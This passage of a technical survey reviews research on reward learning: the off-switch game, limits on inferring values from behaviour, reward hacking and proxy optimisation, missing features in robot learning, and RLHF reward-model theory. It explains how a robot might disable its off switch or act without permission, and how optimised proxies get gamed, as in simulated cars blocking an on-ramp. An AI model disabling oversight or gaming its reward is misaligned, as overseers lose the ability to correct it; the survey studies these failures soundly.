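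Suppose the robot thinks U is 4 with probability 75% and −8 with probability 25%. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average. If the robot waits, a rational person allows the good action and stops the bad one, which is worth 3 on average. In general, the gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

Δ = min( E[U | U > 0]·P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0]·P(U < 0) ).

Here this is 2, the smaller of 3 and 2. This quantity is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could have either sign. The robot wants what the person wants, so a rational person's decision gives it useful information.

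The proof treats U as a single number, so it holds however U depends on features. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) therefore models U as a random variable.

Whether the robot should wait for permission depends on how reliable the person is and how uncertain the robot is. If the person makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, waiting is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2, which is still more than acting is worth. Above a 40% error rate, the robot does better by acting without permission. A robot that is certain the action is good has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to wait, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool.

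The robot can still be certain and wrong about U if it computes U from a list of features that omits whatever is wrong with the action. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch first and investigate afterwards.

### Telling values from mistakes

The off-switch game assumes that the robot knows roughly how people's decisions relate to their values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, prove that the robot can't learn this from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner maps the reward to the policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. A man who eats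 cake every day may love cake and choose well, or hate cake and choose as badly as possible, and watching him for longer wouldn't show which.

A second theorem shows how much regret this can cause. Suppose a robot's policy has value v under some reward R, while the best possible value is B and the worst is W. The robot's regret is B − v. Under the reward −R, all the values change sign, so the regret is v − W. The two regrets add up to B − W, so at least one of them is (B − W)/2 or more. Choosing R to make B − W as large as possible shows that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Observing the person doesn't lower this bound, because R and −R both fit everything the person does.

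Restricting the reward to w·φ doesn't help either, because a learner that allows the weights w normally allows −w too. Knowing the sign of every weight, as Syed and Schapire assumed, would block the argument, but the signs have to come from a source other than the behaviour.

Preferring simple explanations often lets a learner avoid results like this, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here because the simplest explanations are absurd. A reward of zero plus a planner that just reproduces the behaviour can be written as a shorter program than a realistic account of someone's goals and biases. They conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as evidence of someone's values. For example, if a contestant at a spelling bee gets a letter wrong, curses and blushes, the learner could take the embarrassment as a sign that the contestant wanted to spell the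 word correctly.

In practice, learners assume a particular model of behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong that model can be and still let the learner succeed. Let f(R) be the policy the learner expects from someone with reward R, and g(R) the policy that person actually follows. If the true reward is R*, the learner observes g(R*) and looks for a reward R with f(R) = g(R*). One of their standards for success is that R ranks all policies in the same order as R*.

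Two rewards provably rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when they differ by some combination of reward shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing its average. An error in the learner's model is therefore tolerable only if it affects behaviour in the same way as one of these changes to the reward.

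Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning uses the Boltzmann model of how people choose actions, which multiplies the total reward by a number β that measures how reliably they choose the better action. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) shows that a wrong value of β is the only error in this model that is sure to leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Halving β has the same effect as halving the reward, which doesn't affect the ranking. A wrong discount factor γ can change it. Suppose someone with γ = 0.5 is equally likely to choose a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 one step later. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 concludes that the later reward is only about 1.1 times as large as the earlier one.

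With unrestricted rewards, even a tiny error in the discount factor can in principle lead to a badly wrong reward. A list of known features might help by restricting which rewards the learner considers. Skalse shows that under any such restriction, as long as the true reward is still among the candidates, every kind of error the learner tolerated before remains harmless, and some others may become harmless too. For example, an error in the discount factor may matter less if no two candidate rewards differ by shaping.

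### Linear in visits but not in features

Several theorems about badly specified rewards rely on a policy's value being linear in its occupancy measure, which holds whether or not the reward is linear in known features. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a two-state world small enough to show the difference between these two kinds of linearity.

Suppose a security robot patrols a lobby and a storeroom. It starts in either room with equal probability and chooses its next room at each step. The discount factor is γ = 0.5. Going from the lobby to the storeroom earns a reward of 3, going back earns 2, staying in the storeroom earns 2, and staying in the lobby earns 0. The middle columns of the table give the occupancy of each move.

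| Policy | Lobby to lobby | Lobby to storeroom | Storeroom to lobby | Storeroom to storeroom | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the lobby | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Always choose the storeroom | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Alternate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each true value is the sum of the four occupancies weighted by the rewards 0, 3, 2 and 2. Any other four rewards would work the same way.

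Suppose the designer lists two features, whether the robot is in the storeroom and whether it chooses the storeroom next. Staying put and alternating both have a discounted total of 1 on each feature, so any weighted sum of the features gives them the same value, even though one policy is worth 2 and the other 5.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if the rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. In the table, the proxy gives staying in the storeroom a reward of 1 instead of 2. Among the four listed policies, it never ranks a policy above one that is better under the true reward. Its only ranking error is a tie between staying put and always choosing the lobby, so the proxy and the true reward are unhackable on these four policies.

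This changes when the robot can randomise. Suppose it randomises once at the start, alternating with probability 10% and otherwise always choosing the lobby. This policy is worth 1.4 under both rewards, so it is better than staying put under the proxy (where staying put is worth 1) but worse under the true reward (where staying put is worth 2).

Their main theorem shows that, over all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. Mixing policies mixes their occupancies, so the possible occupancies fill a solid region instead of a few isolated points. Both values are linear on this region, so if they increase in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. The same result holds for near-optimal policies alone, or nearly deterministic policies alone, because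 those regions are solid too. But for any finite set of policies that aren't all equivalent, some unhackable pairs of rewards don't rank every policy the same way.

The definition is so strict that it counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy merely undervalues some excellent policy that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of solving climate change, which a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do. They also stress that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gets a positive result by applying the definition to only two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for the learned reward.

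Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also start from a reference policy, which they call the base policy. They require the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy.

Their theorem limits how much can go wrong. Rescale both rewards so that, under the base policy, each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. When the policy changes, the average of this remainder can move by at most √χ², where χ² measures how far the new occupancies (as proportions) have moved from the old ones. Rearranging gives

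true gain ≥ (1/r)·( proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²) ).

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² rises to 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement. The new policy must also avoid anything the base policy never does, since the correlation does not cover such cases.

In one of their experiments, a program controlled a few cars in simulated traffic, with average speed as the proxy for short journeys. Without a penalty for departing from the base policy, the cars blocked a motorway on-ramp to keep traffic on the motorway flowing freely. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. With a χ² penalty on occupancies, at the best strength tried, it rose to −1,150. None of this uses linear features, but the designer needs a reasonable base policy and some idea of r.

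### Leaving out something people care about

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a robot whose proxy for a person's utility omits some attributes of the world. The utility can be any continuous function that increases with every attribute, and limited resources force trade-offs between attributes. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough and, loosely speaking, changing the world too much in any direction is either impossible or bad, then optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level.

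In the proof, the condition guarantees that one of the feasible states with utility of at least u has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, the robot can reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase a listed one. This gives a higher proxy score than any state with utility of at least u, so full optimisation must end with utility below u.

In their example, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the four values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and the proxy includes only the first two. As the system shifts resources towards those two, it may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where utility peaks at 20. It ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, with a utility of 14.1.

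The utility in this example is a plain sum, but the theorem also holds when attributes interact, as long as more of each is always better. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the delivery robot, for which speed is sometimes bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can do better by updating the proxy as the world changes, if the robot moves slowly enough and doesn't waste resources.

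### How many bits a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent about human preferences to make its objective safe. They consider an agent that knows its environment and fully optimises an objective that scores only outcomes. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between what an untrained agent achieves and what an agent optimising an arbitrary objective achieves.

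A simplified case shows why the answer can be large. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. We can imagine sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent will pick the outcome in that group that its objective ranks highest. For the agent's choice to be safe half the time, the objective has to rank a safe outcome first in about half of the groups. That takes about 4 bits per group, or 4 million bits in total.

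The general bound has the same form. It divides a measure of how hard it is to identify a safe outcome by the probability that a capable agent could attain a given outcome. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of them. They also prove that limited optimisation can improve on the untrained agent, even when the objective contains very little information.

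The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one reveals nothing about the others. This is almost the opposite of assuming linear rewards. If reward were a weighted sum of ten known features, ten 32-bit weights (320 bits in total) would specify it to high precision for every outcome.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share a reward. They argue that the number of bits stays large because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. But they still assume that different groups have independent rewards, whereas a feature such as "someone gets hurt" can link the rewards of otherwise unrelated outcomes. How far the theorem applies to real objectives therefore depends on how much of what people value a designer can capture in such features.

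## What happens when features are missing or learned, 2017 to 2026

Nobody can list everything people care about, so a learner often has to interpret behaviour that depends on features missing from its list. From 2017 on, researchers studied how serious the resulting errors can be, mostly with robot arms and small simulations. They also tried to fix the problem by having people teach the missing feature or by having a neural network learn the features.

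### A wrong model can still predict well

In a 2017 essay on IRL with a wrong model of the person, Steinhardt and Evans pointed out that a learner is trained to predict what people do but is meant to find out what they value, which never appears in the data. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A learner that infers the goal could get all 100 right, but if it has a few details of the plan wrong, it may score below 99%, and training would then favor the absurd explanation.

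A fine-grained model might favour the right explanation, because people who study for an exam behave differently in the details from people who study for fun. Steinhardt and Evans find this argument reasonable, but they point to language modelling, where models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted it better than models built on grammatical trees, although linguists thought the trees were closer to the truth.

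Errors like this can occur even if the feature list is complete. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes people know everything may infer that the person wanted a walk. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it to the last day, while a learner estimates how much she values finishing it. If the learner assumes that she is rational apart from random mistakes, after six days it is very confident that finishing is worth less to her than the effort. When she does the task, the learner infers that her choices were mostly random, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. A learner that allows for procrastination never becomes confident that she doesn't care about finishing.

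*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot has the right features and a linear reward but is wrong about which options the person was choosing from. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, fuller bag. If the robot assumes the shopper considered both bags, it infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

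In one grid world, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so demonstrated a long one that crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere, and it inferred badly wrong weights. The results were worst when the robot wrongly assumed that the best option was available to the person, and the person's actual options also included some that the robot had left out. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, under the true reward, of all the options the robot assumes were available, and the robot learns the opposite of what it should.

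Some errors about which options the person had are harmless on average, though. Freedman and colleagues prove this for cases where the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options, A and B, and the robot mistakes A for B exactly as often as B for A. If one mistake causes a loss, the opposite mistake then produces an equal gain.

### Values that depend on a person's picture of the world

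John Wentworth's 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* is about what a feature would have to measure. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from two possible worlds and asks which is better. One world has a genocide in a country that the pictures hardly cover. The person doesn't notice it and ranks the two worlds about equally, even though they prefer the one without the genocide.

According to Wentworth, this happens because people's values are about latent variables, which are things people infer from what they see, such as whether strangers are suffering. A latent variable may have no counterpart in the AI's model of the world, or even in the world itself. For example, someone may want to please the ghosts of their ancestors, which no sensor can detect.

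In the formula w·φ(s), by contrast, the features are functions of the actual state of the world, so a designer using it has to translate that state into the variables in people's heads. Collecting more rankings of pictures doesn't provide this translation, because people rank the pictures without knowing everything that matters to them.

Even a good translation can stop working if the features or concepts behind a reward function break down. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2018 theorem on separating values from mistakes, calls this "model splintering". In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he gives the example of the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light. When physicists gave it up, their earlier results didn't all become false, but someone had to carry them over into a new framework.

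Suppose the delivery robot's *fragile* feature measures whether a parcel would break if shaken. A box of vaccines survives shaking but spoils in the heat, so it counts as ordinary cargo. The feature still returns a number for the box, but that number no longer measures what the robot's owner wanted to know.

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which Armstrong co-wrote, argues that alignment requires a way to extend a concept safely beyond the context in which it was defined. *Reward splintering for AI design* considers an AI that creates and updates its own features. Its designers assign only the reward, which they teach with labelled situations. As the features change, the AI has to work out what the reward means in terms of the new ones, at first by checking with people and later on its own.

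These arguments rely on examples and don't show how often such breakdowns happen. Missing features are easier to study because a researcher can delete a feature from a robot's list and see what the robot learns.

### A push that teaches the wrong lesson

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied a robot arm that carries a cup while people push it to correct its path. The robot picks the path with the lowest cost θ·Φ, where Φ adds up the features along the path. The usual rule for learning from a push is

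θ_new = θ − α( Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path) ),

where α sets the size of the step. If a push reduces the total distance to the table, the cost of distance from the table goes up, and the robot stays lower from then on.

Suppose a woman pushes the robot's arm away because she wants it further from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from her body. Her push also moves the cup closer to the table. The cup's distance from the table is the only listed feature that changed, so the robot learns to keep the cup low.

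Bobu and colleagues' remedy assumes that people don't waste effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes down. Someone who pushes sideways and lowers the cup by accident has pushed much harder than that change required. If u is the actual push and u* is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the listed features, the robot calculates

β̂ = k / ( 2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) ),

where k is the number of joints it can apply force to, here seven. Suppose ‖u‖² is 10. If ‖u*‖² is 9, β̂ is 3.5, and the push was probably about a listed feature. If ‖u*‖² is 1, β̂ is only about 0.39, and the push was probably about something else. The less likely it is that the push concerned a listed feature, the less the robot changes its weights.

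The team recorded the pushes of 12 people, who were asked to correct one particular feature each time, to find out which values of β̂ to expect. They then calculated β̂ with that feature on the robot's list and with it off. β̂ was significantly higher when the feature was on the list (p = 0.0017). When people tried to correct an unlisted feature, their pushes also noticeably changed listed ones, so a robot that learns from every push learns a lot that people didn't intend to teach it.

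The team then had 12 people correct the robot in four tasks while it was learning. When the robot had the relevant feature, the cautious rule did about as well as the usual one. When it lacked the feature, the cautious rule led to significantly less regret (p = 0.001), measured as the distance between the features of the robot's path and those of the desired path. People also reported less unintended learning. But they didn't rate the cautious robot significantly higher on completing the task or on understanding what they wanted, which makes sense because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain still hasn't learned what the push was for.

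### When a missing feature looks like noise

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to whole demonstrations. The robot's features covered efficient movement, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. It considered 19 weight vectors, each with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. All the vectors had length 1, which made their β values comparable. A high β for a weight vector means those weights explain the demonstration well. If β is low for every vector, the robot can stop and ask what the person wants.

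Twelve people guided the arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, and the method worked as intended in two tests. When people were asked to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to infer the right weights with a high β. When they were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a feature that wasn't on the robot's list, the robot spread probability almost evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

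Then the researchers had people stand somewhere else. Some of the paths that avoided the person now also stayed well away from the laptop, and the robot became confident from one of these that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop and took a short route. With all 12 demonstrations the robot was less confident, but it still favoured the explanation that people wanted to protect the laptop.

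The opposite mistake also occurred. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path by that measure went straight down and stayed close to the table. Natural demonstrations therefore looked careless, even though the robot had the right feature. The robot needed all 12 demonstrations to settle on the right weights.

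Bobu and colleagues say that perhaps the biggest limitation of their method is that a demonstration about a missing feature can look like a slightly careless demonstration about a listed one. Making the set of candidate rewards more flexible doesn't solve this, because some wrong candidate is then more likely to fit, and the robot needs many varied demonstrations to rule them all out. The method also can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose, such as the one that led to a misreading of Alice's procrastination.

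A missing interaction can be even harder to detect. With only *fast* and *fragile* as features, the delivery robot's best prediction is a 50% chance of either choice for every parcel. A very low β gives that prediction whatever the weights are, but so does a weight of zero on *fast* with any β. The robot therefore can't distinguish an owner whose rule it can't represent from one who doesn't care about speed, even after seeing more deliveries.

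Sometimes a second source of evidence exposes the problem. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe an assistant that books a flight for someone who asks for the shortest one but has usually bought the cheapest. The options are 9 hours for $1, 5 hours for $2, 2 hours for $6 and 1 hour for $9. Her request implies weights of −1 on dollars and −9 on hours, while her past choices imply −9 on dollars and −1 on hours. At least one of these inferences must rest on a wrong model, so combining them by Bayes' rule can give a meaningless answer. They suggest that the assistant spread its belief over the trade-offs in between, which leaves all four flights in contention, and ask her. But the assistant considers only rewards based on price and duration, so if she chose the cheap flights because they left after breakfast, it will never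 consider the right reward.

### Teaching the robot a missing feature

When a robot can't explain a correction with the features it has, it could ask for more demonstrations and learn a new reward from raw sensor data, as in deep IRL. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) instead has people teach only the missing feature. The person guides the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from above a laptop to the far side of the table.

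*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer version of this work, introduces the term "feature trace" for such a path. Each state in a trace should have a higher feature value than every later state, so a trace through ten states puts 45 pairs in order. The algorithm uses these pairs to learn a function of the raw state, which it adds to the reward as a new feature. In experiments with a physical arm and a user study in simulation, the method needed less data than deep IRL, and its rewards generalised better.

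A trace isolates one feature, while a demonstration of a whole task mixes all the features together. People could also use traces to teach an interaction between features as if it were an ordinary feature. The delivery robot's owner might teach "danger to the cargo" by starting with the robot carrying glassware at full speed and then slowing it down.

However, the robot's owner has to know which feature is missing and be able to demonstrate it. An owner can easily show a robot what counts as too close to a laptop, but can't demonstrate fidelity by guiding the robot's arm from more of it to less.

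### Learned features and spurious correlations

When a neural network learns its features from people's comparisons, nobody has to notice which features are missing, but the network may learn the wrong ones. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) presents the first systematic study of this problem, which earlier researchers had mostly reported as anecdotes. On three benchmark tasks, including one in which a robot feeds a person, policies trained on reward models that predicted preferences well still behaved badly. The reward models had learned spurious correlations, so they rewarded things that accompanied good behaviour in the data but didn't make it good.

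Suppose the delivery robot learns from camera images, and glassware always comes in red boxes in the training data. A network can then predict every preference about speed from the colour of the box. Testing it on new comparisons from the same depot won't reveal the mistake, because colour predicts the preferences just as well there. In a depot that packs glassware in brown boxes, the robot will drive at full speed and break the glass.

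Training a policy can make this worse, because training favours whatever gets a high score. If the robot can repack parcels, it can put the glass in a brown box and drive off fast. The comparisons didn't include this behaviour, so the reward model's accuracy on them doesn't measure how well it scores this case.

Policies can make the same kind of mistake even when the training reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always on the right during training. Agents can confuse running to the right with getting the coin, and nothing in training corrects them.

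A list of features written by hand gives some protection, because the colour of the box is on it only if someone put it there. But correlated features can still be on the list. In the experiment with the cup of coffee, distance to the laptop stood in for distance to the person, and Lavaland had two sensors that agreed only during training. If the list is short, a person can also read it and question a strange weight.

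### Too many features or too few

Designers could avoid missing a feature by listing every one that might matter, but the list will then include irrelevant features. People also may not teach all the relevant ones well. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop may forget about the people nearby.

*Asking Smarter Questions* starts from a list of candidate features and sorts them into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant, using statistics of the demonstrations and a language model's judgment of what matters for the task. The robot keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, discards what it has learned about the poorly taught ones, and assumes that the weights on the irrelevant ones are close to zero. The comparisons it asks for then focus on the poorly taught features, because those are the ones it is uncertain about.

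The researchers tested this in two simulated scenes, each with four relevant features and four distractors, such as a banana or a sponge. After five questions, the method did 13.0% better on average than standard active learning. The largest gain in any configuration was 30.8%, after four questions. Ignoring the distractors explained only part of the improvement. Much of the rest seems to have come from discarding misleading evidence about the poorly taught features.

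In a study with 12 people, both this method and telling people which feature the robot was unsure about significantly improved the learned reward. But the study gave the robot the correct sorting of features into well taught and poorly taught. In simulation, the robot sometimes classed a well-taught feature as poorly taught, discarded good evidence, and did worse until people's answers made up for it. In simulations with a single poorly taught feature, the benefit of directing attention to that feature peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how it trades off against the others.

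In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) tested both redundant features and missing interactions. In bilevel reinforcement learning, one agent, the leader, shapes the environment in which another agent, the follower, pursues its own reward. Here the leader sets the insulation and airflow in a building with eight zones, and the follower runs the heating and cooling. The leader must infer the follower's reward from the follower's behaviour.

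The leader needs to know how the follower will respond to changes in the building, which reward shaping makes difficult. Kusaka and colleagues prove that the leader can solve this problem by changing the building, if the reward is linear in known features. The follower's behaviour in one version of the building is consistent with a set of possible weights on those features. Each new version gives a different set, and the true weights are in all of them. If the versions vary enough, the only remaining uncertainty is a constant added to the reward, which doesn't matter.

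They then gave the leader wrong features. In one test, the follower's true reward included products of the temperature deviations in different zones, while the leader's list had only the square of each zone's deviation. In another, the leader's list included products that were not in the true reward.

| Leader's model of the follower's reward | Leader's return (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Correct features | −129.6 |
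| Missing interactions | −129.5 to −128.4 |
| Two redundant features | −131.8 |
| Five redundant features | −130.9 |
| Three weights fixed at wrong values | −129.9 |
| No account of how the follower responds | −153.2 |

Results were slightly worse with redundant features than with missing interactions, but the differences are about as large as the variation between runs, and each condition had only three to five runs. The two conditions also aren't quite comparable, because adding interactions to the true reward changes how the follower behaves.

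The leader's return is a poor measure of whether it has learned the right reward. In the same building, a method that knew the true reward reached a return of only about −154 even after tuning, because the follower's steep penalties for temperature deviations made the method's updates unstable. Kusaka and colleagues' method ignores combinations of weights that the data hardly constrain. This keeps its updates stable, but it may also hide errors in the feature list. The results show only that one robust method can tolerate missing interactions on one task.

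Omitting a relevant feature is generally more dangerous than including a redundant one, because more data can't correct the omission. With a redundant feature, the true reward is still among the candidates, with a weight of zero on that feature. The learner can find it if the data include cases where the redundant feature varies while the relevant ones stay the same, such as glass packed in boxes of several colours. If a feature or interaction is missing, there may be no correct weights, and the loss can be as large as the 2e/(1−γ) bound allows.

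## Reward models for language models and their theory, 2017 to 2026

Companies that train language models have a neural network learn the features of a good answer from people's judgments, instead of listing them by hand. The network's last step is still a weighted sum of features, and much of the theory treats those features as if they had been fixed in advance.

### Comparisons without a feature list

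Methods from 2012 and 2014 for learning from comparisons assumed a reward linear in hand-coded features, and they worked on small problems, such as controlling a system with four degrees of freedom. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear reward with a neural network to train simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and programs that play Atari games.

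In their system, people watch pairs of one- to two-second clips of a policy's behaviour while the policy is learning, and say which they prefer. A reward network is continually trained to predict these choices, and the policy learns from the predicted reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for most of the tasks. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it's hard to write a reward function by hand.

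The network's rewards predict choices through the formula

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / ( exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) ),

where R(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It works like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. If R is w·φ, it's also the formula that Sadigh and colleagues used to compare robot movements. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) lists their work alongside several language-model papers that fit rewards to preferences in the same way.

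The hidden true rewards in Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks were quadratic functions of quantities such as positions and velocities, so a linear reward with the right products as features could also have represented them. The experiments therefore show that a designer doesn't need to list the features, but they don't show that a reward built from such a list would have failed.

### How a language model scores a response

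A language model normally reads a text and predicts the next word or piece of a word. Its layers turn the text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and the last layer turns these into a prediction. To build a reward model, engineers remove that last layer and put a linear head in its place. The network reads a prompt x and a response y, produces activations φ(x,y), and outputs the score

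r(x,y) = w·φ(x,y).

For training, people compare responses to the same prompt. If they choose y⁺ over y⁻, the Bradley–Terry model and the loss for that comparison are

P = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ) ) ), loss = −log P.

Suppose the chosen response scores 2 and the other scores 1. The model then gives that choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the person had chosen the other response, the loss would have been 1.31. The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither.

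A reward model's score is linear in its last activations because a linear head computes the score from them. We can't infer from this whether people's true reward is linear in anything, because the earlier layers can compute whatever nonlinear functions the task needs. In the extreme case, they could compute the entire reward and store it in a single activation, which the head would give a weight of 1.

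For example, detail usually improves an answer about baking but makes an answer about preparing a poison worse. A weighted sum of *detailed* and *dangerous* can't represent this, for the same reason that a weighted sum of *fast* and *fragile* failed for the delivery robot. But a network can learn an activation that is high only for detailed answers to dangerous questions, and the head can give it a large negative weight. If the network is frozen before the head's weights are fitted, the head can use this combination only if the activations already supply it.

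In practice, the network usually keeps changing. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 language model that came shortly before ChatGPT, with a reward model in which φ could change along with w. So the features in a typical reward model are neither known nor fixed, although the formula looks just like Abbeel and Ng's.

### A guarantee for frozen activations

The best-known theory treats φ as fixed. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that the true reward is exactly w*·φ(x,y) for a known φ with d activations, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. They acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT's φ could also be trained, and say they fix it for simplicity.

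Let ŵ be the weights that make n observed choices most probable. When the comparisons vary in every direction of activation space, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ ≤ (C/κ)·√( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ),

where C is a universal constant and κ depends on how large score differences can be. The matrix Σ comes from the data. If ψ is the difference in activations between the two responses in a comparison, Σ is the average of ψψᵀ. Multiplying out the left side gives

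‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ² = average of ( (ŵ − w*)·ψ )² over the comparisons.

The left side is therefore the typical error in the predicted score difference, for the pairs that people actually compared.

With 4,096 activations, 100,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.20. Halving it takes four times as many comparisons. If all the parameters of a seven-billion-parameter model could change, and d counted them, the square root would be about 265. Networks of that size often generalise far better than their parameter count would suggest, but the much smaller square root shows why a theorist would want to freeze φ.

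The proof also includes a constant, 1/κ = 2 + exp(g) + exp(−g), where g is the largest possible score difference. For g = 2 this is about 9.5, which raises the 0.20 to 1.9, almost as large as g. For g = 4 the 0.20 becomes about 11.5, which guarantees nothing. Large differences are hard to measure from choices. People choose the better response 98.2% of the time when the difference is 4 and 99.3% when it is 5, and telling those rates apart takes many answers. Like Abbeel and Ng's bound on demonstrations, the formula is more useful for showing how the error shrinks than for estimating its size.

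A good fit to the training comparisons is weak evidence that the assumption holds. If there are fewer than 4,096 comparisons and their differences ψ are linearly independent, then for any set of answers, even coin flips, there are weights that reproduce it. Testing whether the frozen activations contain what people care about requires comparisons that the learner hasn't seen.

People often rank several responses at once instead of comparing two. InstructGPT's training split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting these pairs also converges to the right weights, although fitting the whole ranking at once is more efficient when there is a lot of data.

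Zhu and colleagues also analyse rewards that are nonlinear in their parameters. Their bound for these rewards has an extra term that depends on how sharply the reward function curves, and this term doesn't shrink as n grows. For a linear reward the curvature is zero and the term disappears. They leave open whether a better proof could remove it for nonlinear rewards. They do show, without assuming linearity, that the true parameters minimise the loss given unlimited data, as long as the model can represent the true reward. Their analysis thus relies on linearity to show how fast the estimates improve with more data.

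### Coverage and pessimism

A small typical error on the compared pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example that has four possible responses and two features that matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

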